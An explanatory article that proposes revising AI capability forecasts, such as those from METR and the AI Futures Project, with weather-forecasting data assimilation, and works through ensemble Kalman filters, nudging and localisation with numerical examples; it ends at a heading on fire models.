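# Revising AI capability forecasts with sequential data assimilation from weather forecasting

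## How weather forecasts and AI capability forecasts are revised today

Data assimilation combines a model's forecast with observations to estimate the present state of a changing system. Meteorologists developed it for numerical weather prediction, in which a computer uses equations for the atmosphere to calculate its future state, and researchers have since applied it to rivers, groundwater and the atmosphere of Mars. People who forecast the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. They extend a trend, and when new test results arrive, they have to decide how far to move the forecast. They mostly refit the trend to all the data or use their judgement, whereas weather centres weight the forecast and the observations according to the estimated error of each. Applying that rule to AI requires an estimate of the error in an AI test, which is much harder to obtain than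 the error of a thermometer.

### The forecast cycle

A weather centre usually starts with a forecast, made a few hours earlier, of what the atmosphere should be like now. It compares this forecast with measurements from balloons, satellites, ground stations, ships and aircraft, some of which arrive hourly. It then moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurements and starts the next forecast from the corrected state. The centre repeats this every few hours, so each forecast retains some information from every earlier observation.

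Without the corrections, the model would drift away from the real atmosphere because its starting state is always slightly wrong, its equations are simplified, and small initial differences grow into large ones. A model left to run uncorrected for weeks still produces plausible weather, but it no longer matches the actual weather.

Overwriting the forecast with each measurement also works badly, because measurements contain errors and the quantities in a model have to be consistent with one another. Lewis Fry Richardson, who published the first numerical weather forecast in 1922, spent at least six weeks computing a six-hour forecast by hand for two points in central Europe. He predicted a pressure change of 145 millibars, which was wrong by two orders of magnitude. Most of the error came from his starting values, in which the pressures and winds were out of balance.

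A driver with a poor fuel gauge goes through the same cycle on a small scale. Say the driver filled the 50-litre tank this morning and the car usually burns 7 litres per 100 kilometres. The *state* is the set of unknown quantities the driver wants to track, here the fuel left in the tank and the rate at which the engine is burning it. The *trend model* is the rule for predicting how the state changes. Here it subtracts 7 litres for every 100 kilometres, which leaves 36 litres after 200 kilometres. Headwinds and traffic make real consumption deviate from the rule, and forecasters call the allowance for these deviations *process noise*.

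The gauge shows a needle position rather than litres. The *observation operator* is the function that gives the measurement a given state should produce. With 36 litres in the tank, the needle should stand at 0.72 of full, but it stands at 0.62. The *innovation* is the actual measurement minus the forecast measurement, which here is minus 0.10 of a tank, or 5 litres less than expected. Part of that may be *observation error*, the difference between the measurement and what the observation operator gives for the true state. Fuel sloshing to one side on a hill would cause such an error.

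A driver who trusts the gauge and the arithmetic equally will settle on 33.5 litres. This is the *revised estimate*, which meteorologists call the analysis. The driver should also suspect that the engine is burning about 8.25 litres per 100 kilometres, and correcting the rate may matter more for the rest of the journey than correcting the level. Equal trust is an assumption, and forecasting methods differ in how they set the weight. An ensemble Kalman filter computes it from the spread among many parallel forecasts, while nudging, an older and simpler method, pulls the forecast towards the observations with a strength chosen in advance.

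### What AI forecasters measure

For AI, the state is the level of capability and its growth rate, and nobody can observe either directly. Forecasters mainly use three kinds of measurement.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a marking scheme, and an AI system's score is usually the share of problems it gets right. The score measures performance on those problems only. Once the best systems score near the maximum, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, which evaluators call saturation.

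The *time horizon*, which the non-profit evaluator METR introduced in March 2025, measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete by how long they take a human expert. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon does not measure how long the system itself works.

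A *capability index* gives each AI model one number, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. This lets forecasters compare models on a common scale even when no single test suits them all. One widely used index is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project assumed a leading value of 161 on this index in August 2026 and a rise of 15 points a year.

Measurements of AI capability are fewer and less regular than weather observations. One time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and some notable models never get one. The measurements also saturate. When a model completes nearly all the tasks in a test, its score is consistent with a range of high capability levels. In May 2026 METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

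### Refitting the trend

Forecasters usually incorporate a new result by adding it to the data and refitting the trend. METR (2026) did this in January after enlarging its set of tasks. It re-estimated the newer models, kept the old estimates for three early ones, and got the same long-run doubling time as before, 196 days. A refit can also change existing estimates. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in the statistical model lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

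Anyone with the data can repeat a refit, and the slope it gives is fairly stable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves changed a good deal more.

That stability is a drawback when the pace changes. An ordinary fitted line gives a model from 2020 the same weight as one from last month, so it is slow to reflect a recent acceleration and understates it. The analyst can fit a separate line to recent models, but then has to choose where it begins. METR did this in a November 2026 study of the AI company Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, METR estimated that an index of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before,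 about 29 points a year against 15. The 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Forecasters who suspect that the fitted trend is out of date usually adjust it by judgement. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, did this on 14 January 2026 and described the steps in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The longest measured 50% horizon was then about five hours, for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. If it doubled a little less than twice a year, it would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra thought recent growth might be faster, so she raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

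Then METR measured the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after its predecessor, at about 12 hours. The long-run trend implied roughly six and a half hours. On 5 March, seven weeks after making her forecast, Cotra dropped it and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if it was still measurable.

The new measurement alone can't account for that revision. Its 95% interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, included the value on the old trend, and Cotra declined to take the figure literally. Much of the revision rested on other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a human more than eight hours. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. These results are good reasons to raise the forecast, but they don't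 determine by how much, and Cotra gave no percentiles for the new guess.

In January Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would take over all of AI research and development by the end of the year. Other forecasters said this seemed a bit high, but by March 10% felt about right to her again, according to the full post on Planned Obsolescence. The probability of full automation was therefore unchanged, while the guess for the time horizon had quadrupled. Both may be reasonable, since research also takes judgement and creativity that software tasks do not test, but readers cannot check whether the two revisions are consistent.

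By November, the forecasts could be compared with METR's updated results, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had added far longer and more open-ended tasks for this update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the result as a horizon of about one work week, doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the January median was too low and its 80th percentile was about right. Reaching 100 hours would take nearly five more months at that pace, so the March guess looks too high. An over-correction would produce this pattern, but this is only one case, and the tasks changed between the forecast and the check.

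### The AI Futures Project's update of April 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a simulation with many adjustable parameters. The simulation's outputs include the arrival date of an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 2 April 2026, moved that date forward for two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

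| | Previous forecast | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Present doubling time of the horizon, Kokotajlo | 5.5 months | 4 months |
| Present doubling time of the horizon, Lifland | 5.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | 3 years | 1 year |
| Median arrival date, Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
| Median arrival date, Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 |

The AI Futures Project gave three reasons for the shorter doubling time. METR's new version of its measurement showed a faster trend than the old one, the latest models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, and the forecasters had reconsidered the growth rate implied by the existing data. Kokotajlo cut the required horizon because he found Opus 4.6 impressive.

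In an AI Futures Project comment thread, Lifland answered a reader's question by explaining why the two forecasters still differed. Starting from Kokotajlo's settings, lengthening the doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months moves the arrival date four months, from June to October 2028. Raising the required horizon from one year to Lifland's own 125 years then moves it another fourteen months, to December 2029. The required horizon, which rests on an opinion about what the job demands, therefore had a larger effect than the doubling time, the parameter closest to the measurements. Lifland attributed the biggest remaining difference to "vibes" and not to any parameter.

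### Can anyone audit such a revision?

One critic objected to how the April update was explained and scheduled. Kokotajlo's date had moved by about 18 months. The critic estimated that around half of that shift came from the cut in the required horizon, and the only reason given for the cut was that a model had been impressive. Readers could not tell what had impressed Kokotajlo, or when between December and April he changed his mind. Five days after the update, Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, but the next scheduled revision was months away. The critic wanted forecasters to use version control, as programmers do, with each forecaster keeping a probability distribution in a public file and attaching a dated reason to every change.

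A member of the AI Futures Project replied in the comments that, as they understood it, the proposal differed from existing practice by putting many forecasters on one platform and by encouraging small, frequent updates, whereas the group bundled its changes into quarterly posts. The member said the group could make frequent updates on its own by changing its website whenever a view shifted. They promised to consider this but worried that an ongoing commitment might be a hassle.

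The complaint is partly right. The group publishes its parameters, and Lifland's answer shows that anyone can change one and see how the forecast date moves. But outsiders can't reconstruct how the group gets from a test result to a new parameter value, and more frequent posts wouldn't show them. The critic assumed a value for Mythos Preview that METR had not yet measured, and calculated that the 80% horizon was now doubling in about 34 to 40 days. Another reader objected that the jump came from a one-off increase in the model's size and would not recur soon. As in the driver example, the question is whether a surprising reading should change the estimated level, the estimated rate or neither, and a dated note saying "impressed" doesn't answer it.

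Later in the year the group's revisions became more explicit. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had estimated real progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July, with more data, the estimate was about 75%. In August the AI Futures Project used stated weights to combine three methods of estimating when the Automated Coder would arrive, and Kokotajlo then moved the result one month earlier to account for the 75% figure. The weight given to the evidence is recorded in this case, but it is still a judgement.

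The November revision came closest to the weather centres' practice. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%. They kept the model, selected the simulated trajectories that matched the new estimate, and took a new forecast from those. The median date for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI that could replace a company's whole human research staff, was February 2027. When they also required the trajectories to match a factor of 1.2 in May, the predicted arrival moved later.

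Data assimilation uses an observation to correct a set of forecasts. When an observation falls in the outer 4% of a forecast, the model or the observation may be wrong. Selecting the trajectories that agree with the observation assumes that the observation is right. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model but reached no strong conclusions. The observation was also uncertain. METR credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up, but described that figure as a guess.

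### What a sequential method would add

Meteorologists also began by adjusting forecasts by hand, from experience, which they called subjective analysis. Later methods gave explicit weights to the forecast and the observations. Applied to AI capability, a sequential method would require the forecaster to state, before a result arrives, how much error to expect in the forecast and in the measurement. The size of the correction would follow from those figures. Each correction would also leave a record of the predicted and actual measurements, the difference between them (the innovation), the weight and the revised estimate, so a critic could dispute a particular entry.

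Data assimilation would put a number on how much new data should reduce a forecast's uncertainty, which AI forecasters now judge by feel. A reader asked the AI Futures Project how much another year of data should reduce the uncertainty about when the Automated Coder will arrive. The group replied that the uncertainty should fall on average but could easily rise, because evidence of slower progress spreads the possible dates over more years. In the standard Kalman filter, the uncertainty left in the state after a measurement depends on the assumed errors and not on the measured value, so the forecaster can calculate it beforehand. The spread of arrival dates could still widen, for the reason the group gave.

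Using these methods to forecast AI capability is a proposal. None of the forecasters described here runs an ensemble Kalman filter or nudges a forecast by a fixed rule.

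## Correcting a forecast with an ensemble Kalman filter or by nudging

An ensemble Kalman filter and nudging both multiply the innovation by a number called the *gain* and add the result to the forecast. A gain of 0 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a gain of 1 replaces it with the observation. The filter computes a new gain for every observation, whereas nudging uses the same gain throughout.

### Combining two uncertain estimates

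Suppose a forecast puts the temperature at 20 °C and a thermometer reads 23 °C. Let *P* be the variance of the forecast error, meaning the average of its square, and let *R* be the variance of the observation error. Assume that the two errors are independent and that each follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero.

If the true temperature is *x*, the probability of a forecast of 20 is proportional to exp(−(x − 20)²/2P), and the probability of a reading of 23 is proportional to exp(−(x − 23)²/2R). By Bayes' theorem, the probability of *x* given both numbers is proportional to the product of the two. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the most probable temperature is the one that minimises

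(x − 20)²/2P + (x − 23)²/2R

The slope of this expression is zero where (x − 20)/P = (23 − x)/R. Solving for *x* gives 20 + 3P/(P + R), which is the forecast plus a fraction of the innovation. In general:

- gain: K = P/(P + R)
- revised estimate = forecast + K × innovation
- revised variance = (1 − K)P

The last line comes from the same expression. The sum of two quadratics is a quadratic, so the revised distribution is also Gaussian, and one over its variance is 1/*P* + 1/*R*. The variance is therefore (1 − *K*)*P*, which is smaller than both *P* and *R*. Even a poor observation reduces the uncertainty, provided the forecaster has stated the observation's variance correctly. For the driver with the fuel gauge, *P* equalled *R* and *K* was 0.5.

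Any average that gives weight *w* to the observation and 1 − *w* to the forecast has an error variance of (1 − *w*)²P + *w*²R. This is smallest when *w* is P/(P + R), whether or not the two distributions are bell curves.

After the correction, the model runs forward to the next observation and the error changes again. If the model multiplies a small error by *m* over that interval, and the process noise has variance *Q*, the forecast variance becomes m² times the revised variance, plus *Q*. In the atmosphere *m* is usually above 1, because small errors grow. In a simple trend model, most of the new uncertainty has to come from *Q*. If a model holds a temperature constant, with *P* = 3.33, *R* = 1 and no process noise, the first reading gets a weight of 0.77, the second 0.43 and the eleventh only 0.09. The falling weights are sensible if the temperature is constant, but if it starts to change,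 the estimate will hardly follow. A filter that tracks a level and a growth rate without process noise gives the same answer as a straight line fitted to all the data, so it is just as slow to reflect an acceleration.

### Correcting quantities that nobody measured

A weather model tracks many quantities at once, and a measurement of one contains information about others. Forecasters therefore write the state as a vector *x*, a list of all the unknown quantities, and *P* becomes a covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the error variance of each quantity. The other entries hold covariances, which are positive when the errors in two quantities tend to have the same sign. The observation operator becomes a matrix *H*, so that *Hx* is the list of measurements that the forecast predicts. For a list of actual measurements *y*, Whitaker (2011), in *Developments in Ensemble Data Assimilation*, gives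 the update as

- K = PHᵀ(HPHᵀ + R)⁻¹
- revised state = x + K(y − Hx)
- revised covariance = (I − KH)P

Here ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix, ⁻¹ is the matrix version of division, and *I* is the matrix equivalent of 1. With a single measurement, the first line gives the gain for any quantity as its covariance with the predicted measurement, divided by the sum of the predicted measurement's variance and *R*.

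This rule also updates the driver's estimate of fuel consumption, which the car has no instrument to measure. If all the uncertainty about the fuel level comes from consumption, the gain for consumption is minus half the gain for the level, or −0.25, because each extra litre per 100 kilometres leaves 2 litres less in the tank after 200 kilometres. Multiplying that gain by an innovation of −5 litres raises the estimate by 1.25, from 7 to 8.25 litres per 100 kilometres. A measurement of AI capability could correct the estimated growth rate in the same way.

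Links between weather variables can be less obvious. In *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of a single temperature reading over the North Pacific that was 1 °C above the forecast. The covariances linked the extra warmth to a clockwise circulation at and above the site, so the reading would also correct the wind forecast, in roughly the pattern that theory predicts for those latitudes.

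In weather forecasting, the covariance matrix *P* can be too large to store and far too large to carry forward in time. An operational weather model can have about a billion variables, according to *The convergence of machine learning and data assimilation in Earth system science* (Arcucci, Healy and colleagues, 2026), which collects the views of 35 experts. *P* would then have 10¹⁸ entries.

### The ensemble filter, step by step

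In 1994 Geir Evensen, a Norwegian oceanographer, proposed estimating the covariances from an ensemble. The forecaster runs a number of forecasts from slightly different starting states and measures how they vary together. Vetra-Carvalho (2019), in *The Ensemble Kalman filter*, puts the usual number in weather forecasting at between 10 and 100. One cycle has four steps:

1. Run every member forward to the time of the observation, adding a random draw of process noise to each.
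2. Apply the observation operator to every member to get the measurement it predicts, and compute the variance of those predictions and their covariance with each quantity in the state.
3. Compute the gain from these sample values and the assumed *R*.
4. Correct each member with its own innovation, using a slightly different copy of the observation for each.

The forecaster never has to write out *P* or *H*. Step 2 only requires a program that converts a state into a predicted measurement, which is convenient when a satellite measures radiation but the model represents temperature and humidity.

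For example, four ensemble members forecast 18, 19, 21 and 22 °C here and 15, 16, 17 and 18 °C at a nearby town. The means are 20 and 16.5 °C. The sample variance here is 3.33, which is the sum of the squared deviations, 4 + 1 + 1 + 4, divided by one less than the number of members. The covariance between the two places is 2.33, calculated the same way but with the products of each member's two deviations in place of the squares. A thermometer here then reads 23 °C, with an error variance of 1.

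The gain is 3.33/(3.33 + 1) = 0.77 here and 2.33/(3.33 + 1) = 0.54 at the town. An innovation of 3 °C therefore raises the mean by 2.3 °C here and by 1.6 °C at the town, although the town has no thermometer. The table shows each member's correction.

| Member | Forecast here | Forecast at the town | Copy of the reading | Revised here | Revised at the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 15 | 23.87 | 22.5 | 18.2 |
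| 2 | 19 | 16 | 22.13 | 21.4 | 17.7 |
| 3 | 21 | 17 | 22.13 | 21.9 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 22 | 18 | 23.87 | 23.4 | 19.0 |
| Mean | 20 | 16.5 | 23 | 22.3 | 18.1 |
| Variance | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.41 |

The copies of the reading differ because the reading is uncertain. If all four members used exactly 23 °C, each would move 77% of the way to it, and their variance would fall to 0.18 instead of the correct (1 − K)P, or 0.77. Evensen's first version of the filter had this fault, and researchers corrected it in 1998 by adding random errors of variance *R* to the observation. The errors in the table have a variance of exactly 1 and are uncorrelated with the forecasts, so the updated variance is exactly (1 − K)P. Random draws would match it only approximately, and with few members the extra noise does some harm.

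Square-root filters avoid it. They correct the mean with the actual reading and then shrink the members' deviations from the mean by a calculated factor. Here that factor is √(1 − K), or 0.48, and the revised members are 21.3, 21.8, 22.8 and 23.3 °C. These members have the right mean and variance, and the method uses no random numbers.

Both versions of the filter move members, whereas a *particle filter* leaves them where they are and gives more weight to those that agree with the observation. *Understanding the Ensemble Kalman Filter* (Katzfuss, Stroud and Wikle, 2016) points out that moving members avoids a common failure of reweighting, in which nearly all the weight ends up on a few of them. The AI Futures Project's November revision was closer to a particle filter, and few of its simulated trajectories could match the new estimate. An ensemble Kalman filter would have moved all the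 trajectories, but might have moved some to combinations of values that the model would never produce.

### Small ensembles

Four members are enough to show the arithmetic but not to estimate a correlation. Suppose the errors at two places are unrelated. If they are Gaussian, a sample of four is equally likely to give any correlation between −1 and 1, so half the time it will be above 0.5 or below −0.5. The example's correlation of 0.99 would be unusual by chance for a single pair of places, but a weather model has so many pairs that some unrelated ones will look just as closely linked. These false correlations shrink slowly as the ensemble grows, with a typical size of 0.23 for 20 members and 0.10 for 100. Because of them, a reading in one country would make small, meaningless changes to the estimated weather on the other side of the world.

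The standard remedy is *localisation*, in which the forecaster reduces the effect of an observation with distance and sets it to zero beyond some limit, because strong correlations between distant places are probably accidental. Kotsuki, Shiraishi and Okazaki (2025), in *Ensemble data assimilation to diagnose AI-based weather prediction models*, did this by increasing the assumed observation error for distant places. They multiplied the error variance by exp(½(d/L)²), where *d* is the distance along the ground and *L* is a localisation scale that the forecaster sets. If *L* were 600 kilometres and the second town in the example were also 600 kilometres away, its correction would fall from 1.6 to 1.4 °C. At 1,200 kilometres it would be 0.65 °C. A larger *L* keeps more real information but also lets in more false correlations.

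Small ensembles also tend to be too narrow. Toedtli and colleagues mention two reasons. The ensemble update tends to underestimate the revised variance, and errors in the model itself may not show up as differences between members. A narrow ensemble leads to a low gain. Suppose the forecast error variance is really 3.33 but the members' variance is only 0.33. The gain is then 0.25 instead of 0.77, and the computed variance after the update is 0.25 when the actual error variance is 1.94. The next forecast starts from an ensemble that is again too narrow, so the next observation also gets too little weight. After enough cycles, this can lead to what meteorologists call *filter divergence*, where the members agree closely on a wrong value and new observations have almost no effect on them.

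To prevent it, forecasters widen the ensemble artificially, which is called *inflation*. The simplest way is to multiply the forecast variance by a constant. Doubling it in the temperature example raises the gain from 0.77 to 0.87. Two other methods restore some of the spread that the update removed. *Relaxation to prior spread* scales up the revised deviations until their standard deviation lies at a chosen point between its values before and after the update. A setting of 0.75 moves it three quarters of the way back to the earlier value, so the revised standard deviation in the example would be 1.59 °C instead of 0.88 °C. *Relaxation to prior perturbations* mixes each member's old deviation from the mean with its new one, which also restores part of the old pattern. The settings can't be derived from theory, so forecasters find them by trial or estimate them from past innovations. They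 can also use those innovations to check the assumed observation errors.

Much of this trouble arises because weather forecasters have a billion variables and only enough computing power for a hundred forecasts. An AI forecast that tracked two quantities could use 100,000 ensemble members on a laptop, and false correlations would be negligible. It would still need process noise or inflation to allow for a wrong trend model, because adding members does not reveal an error they all share.

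### When the update is exact

The Kalman update gives the exact probability distribution of the state under conditions listed in Bach (2025), *Machine Learning in Data Assimilation*. The starting uncertainty, process noise and observation errors must be Gaussian, and the noise and observation errors must be independent from one time to the next. The covariances *Q* and *R* must be known, and the observation errors must average zero. The original Kalman filter also requires the model and the observation operator to be linear, so that a given change in the state always has a proportional effect. The filtering paper *Learning to Bias* (2026) states that the ensemble version matches the Kalman update when the state and the observation are jointly Gaussian and the ensemble is very large.

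No weather centre meets these conditions exactly, but some departures matter little. If the errors are not Gaussian but the other conditions hold, the result is still the best available weighted average, though its variance no longer fully describes the uncertainty. The average can be misleading when the possibilities fall into separate groups, as when a forecast puts a fire front in the wrong place.

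An error in *R* is more serious because nothing in the update reveals it. Suppose the thermometer in the example has an error variance of 9, but the forecaster enters 1. The reading still gets a weight of 0.77, and the computed variance falls to 0.77. The actual error variance, from the formula for a weighted average, is 0.23² × 3.33 + 0.77² × 9, or about 5.5. The revised estimate is therefore worse than the uncorrected forecast, whose variance was 3.33, but the filter's output shows a large improvement.

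A constant bias does not average out either. If the thermometer always reads 2 °C too high, the first correction introduces an error of 1.5 °C. With the same gain, the second reading raises the error to 1.9 °C, and further readings soon bring it close to the full 2 °C. The computed variance stays small throughout.

### Nudging

Hoke and Anthes brought nudging into meteorology in 1976. A Kalman filter stops the model at the time of the observation and changes its state all at once. Nudging adds an extra term to the model's equations and lets the model keep running. If the equations give the rate of change of the state as F(x), the nudged version is

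dx/dt = F(x) + G(y − Hx)

The term in brackets is the innovation. The coefficient *G* sets how fast the model moves towards the observation, and the forecaster chooses it beforehand. Suppose the model would hold the temperature at 20 °C without nudging, the reading stays at 23 °C for six hours, and *G* is 0.25 per hour. The gap between them shrinks by a factor of exp(−1.5), or 0.22, and the temperature ends at 22.3 °C, as it did in the Kalman example.

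Nudging is therefore a filter with a fixed gain. Over a short time step Δt, the new state is the model's forecast plus GΔt times the innovation, which is the Kalman update with the constant GΔt in place of the computed *K*. *Continuous data assimilation of large eddy simulation by lattice Boltzmann method* (2023) uses nudging as a reference for an ensemble Kalman filter and writes it in this form, with a single constant between 0 and 1 chosen through trial runs. *Back and forth nudging algorithm for data assimilation problems* describes standard nudging as a sub-optimal Kalman filter.

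Correcting a model gradually helps keep its variables in balance. Richardson's forecast of 1922 failed because his starting pressures and winds were out of balance, and a sudden correction to one variable can cause the same fault. With nudging, the model's equations adjust the other variables as it runs. Hoke and Anthes tested the method on three models of fluid flow and obtained accurate, balanced fields from inaccurate, unbalanced first guesses. Regional forecasters have used nudging in the 6 to 12 hours before a forecast begins to pull the winds, temperature and water vapour towards analysed values.

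Auroux and Blum (2008), in *A nudging-based data assimilation method*, explain that modellers choose the coefficient by experiment, so that the nudging term is strong enough to bring the model to the observations but still small beside the physical terms. With a coefficient of zero, the observations have no effect on the model, and with an infinite one, they replace its values. *Neural Operator-Based Nonlinear Nudging for Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2025) calls nudging an empirical approach, in contrast to Kalman filters, which come from probability theory. Auroux and Blum show, however, that if *R* is known, a gain based on its inverse has a theoretical justification and gives more weight to accurate instruments. They used a single constant in their experiments, partly because *R* is usually not well known.

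A fixed gain can even be the right one. In the temperature example, the variance after the update is 0.77. If it grows by 2.56 before each new reading, the forecast variance is always 3.33 and the computed gain is always 0.77. With regular readings of constant quality, a forecaster could calculate the gain once and discard the ensemble.

Nudging avoids most of the ensemble Kalman filter's computing because it needs one model run instead of dozens, and no covariances. *An Assessment of Ensemble Kalman Filter and Azouani-Olson-Titi Algorithms for Data Assimilation* (Ning and Victor, 2024) compares the filter with a modern form of nudging that first interpolates the observations over the whole area. Ning and Victor used two standard fluid equations, measured only the larger-scale part of the flow, and tried to recover the rest. They found that nudging needed significantly less computing and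 that the filter was highly sensitive to the number of ensemble members, with some runs using 500. However, the test suited nudging because the model was exact and observation quality did not vary within a run.

Nudging does worse than a Kalman filter when the quality of the readings varies. If the next reading comes from a poor thermometer with an error variance of 9, a Kalman filter with the right *R* lowers the gain to 0.27 and ends with an error variance of 2.4. Nudging keeps the gain at 0.77 and ends with 5.5, which is worse than ignoring the reading. With an excellent thermometer, whose error variance is 0.1, nudging corrects too little and ends with 0.24, compared with 0.10 for the filter.

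| Error variance of the reading | Gain, Kalman filter | Error variance afterwards, Kalman filter | Error variance afterwards, nudging at 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 2.4 | 5.5 |

AI measurements vary in quality, and a fixed gain would give METR's very uncertain result for Claude Opus 4.6 the same weight as a much more precise one. Simple nudging also corrects only the quantity that the instrument measures. The nearby town would warm only if the model carried heat there, and a growth rate would not change unless the forecaster added a second coefficient for it. Nudging does not estimate the remaining uncertainty either. But its one assumption is easy to see, and a forecaster with no credible value for *R* loses less by using it, because a filter needs that value to do better.

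### Current practice in weather forecasting

Most global weather centres now combine an ensemble Kalman filter with a variational method, according to Toedtli and colleagues. A *variational* method finds the state that minimises a sum of penalties for departing from the forecast and from the observations. The sum is like the expression for the temperature above, but with far more variables. The ensemble supplies the covariances for the forecast penalty. The variational step produces the main estimate, and the centre then shifts the ensemble so that its mean matches that estimate.

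*Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Data Assimilation* (Takeshima, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) reports that several centres, including those of Germany, Canada and Japan, use a square-root version of the filter called the local ensemble transform Kalman filter. This filter updates each point on the map separately, using nearby observations, so a large computer can update many points at once.

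Machine-learning models have changed the forecast step more than the correction step. Arcucci and colleagues write that these models now outperform the best physics-based ones for many important quantities when both start from the same state. But conventional data assimilation still produces that starting state and the decades of past weather records the models train on. The European weather centre's AI system, which became operational in February 2025, takes its starting conditions from the centre's physics-based system.

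### An ensemble Kalman filter on an AI weather model

Kotsuki and colleagues tested whether an ensemble Kalman filter would work with forecasts from an AI model. They used ClimaX, a neural network from Microsoft, and described the experiment as the first success of its kind with an AI model of the global atmosphere. They retrained ClimaX on weather records from 2006 to 2015 so that it predicted every variable it needed as input for its next forecast. Their version had a coarse grid of 64 by 32 points and seven vertical levels.

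When ClimaX was started on 1 January 2017 and fed its own six-hour forecasts without correction, it drifted away from the real weather and eventually produced impossibly low temperatures over the Pacific.

The researchers then ran a 20-member ensemble through 2017, correcting it every six hours. They created the observations by adding Gaussian noise to recorded values at the sites of imaginary weather balloons. They assimilated temperature, wind and humidity, and tried five localisation scales.

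| Localisation scale | Result |
|---|---|
| 400 km | Errors fell throughout the year but stayed higher than at 500 to 700 km |
| 500 km | Stable for the year |
| 600 km | Stable, with the lowest errors for most variables |
| 700 km | Stable, but the correction made some variables slightly worse |
| 800 km | Filter divergence after September |

The filter kept ClimaX close to the real atmosphere for a year, while the model alone had drifted away. It also improved estimates of the height of pressure surfaces, which the simulated balloons did not measure, so the covariances contained useful information. But they were not good everywhere, as winds showed no clear improvement and estimates got worse in some places around the observing sites. The benefits for unmeasured places and variables were clearest in the Southern Hemisphere, where observations are sparse.

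The inflation factor exceeded 5, while an earlier system with a physics-based model had needed about 2 at most. In the temperature example, multiplying the forecast variance by 5 would raise the gain from 0.77 to 0.94. Kotsuki and colleagues concluded that small differences between ClimaX forecasts grow too slowly, which makes the ensemble too narrow, and that the model probably also has larger errors of its own. A model can thus make good forecasts even though the spread of its ensemble is a poor estimate of their uncertainty. The experiment was easier than real forecasting because the researchers had added the noise themselves and so knew *R* exactly, and because their observation operator only had to pick values from the grid.

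Takeshima and colleagues, from the same group, removed that advantage by assimilating real measurements from 2016 and 2017. When the dataset gave no error for an observation, they assumed a constant one, such as 1 °C for temperature, and they rejected any observation that differed from the forecast by more than ten times its assumed error. Stability depended on how they inflated the ensemble. With relaxation to prior spread, which usually works better with physics-based models, errors rose at every setting they tried. Relaxation to prior perturbations kept the system stable for the full two years and worked best at a setting of 0.9, which means that each member's final deviation from the ensemble mean was 90% its deviation before the update and 10% its deviation after. This is probably because each update left the members slightly unphysical, and ClimaX was less able than a physics-based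 model to restore a realistic state.

By November 2026 a stronger AI model no longer needed such heavy correction. Toedtli and colleagues tested two versions of a system like those at weather centres on a month of real observations from 2018, including satellite data. Both versions used a physics-based model for the main forecast. One also used that model to run the 20-member ensemble, while the other used Google DeepMind's GraphCast. The same inflation settings worked best for both. With GraphCast, the main six-hour forecasts had errors as low or lower at most heights, but they were worse near the top of the model, where GraphCast's levels end and the researchers had to extrapolate. GraphCast supplied only the covariances in this system, so the result does not show that it could also replace the physics-based model in the main forecast.

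## Correcting a fire forecast when the fire is in the wrong place

Fire models often put the fire in the wrong place. A standard ensemble Kalman filter cannot move it directly, because the filter adds a correction to the temperature, or some other quantity, at each point on the map. These corrections have much the same effect as moving the fire when it is only slightly out of place, but the filter fails when the error is larger.

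Mandel, Beezley and colleagues (2007) explain why in *Data Assimilation for Wildland Fires*. The burning zone is thin, only centimetres wide in some grass fires, so nearly every point on the map is either burning or close to air temperature. If the position of the front is uncertain, a nearby point has two likely temperatures, and a bell curve centred between them peaks at temperatures the point is unlikely to have. Mistakes also last longer than in other models. A false plume in an air-pollution model soon disperses, but a false fire keeps burning and may grow.

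### Averaging two fires

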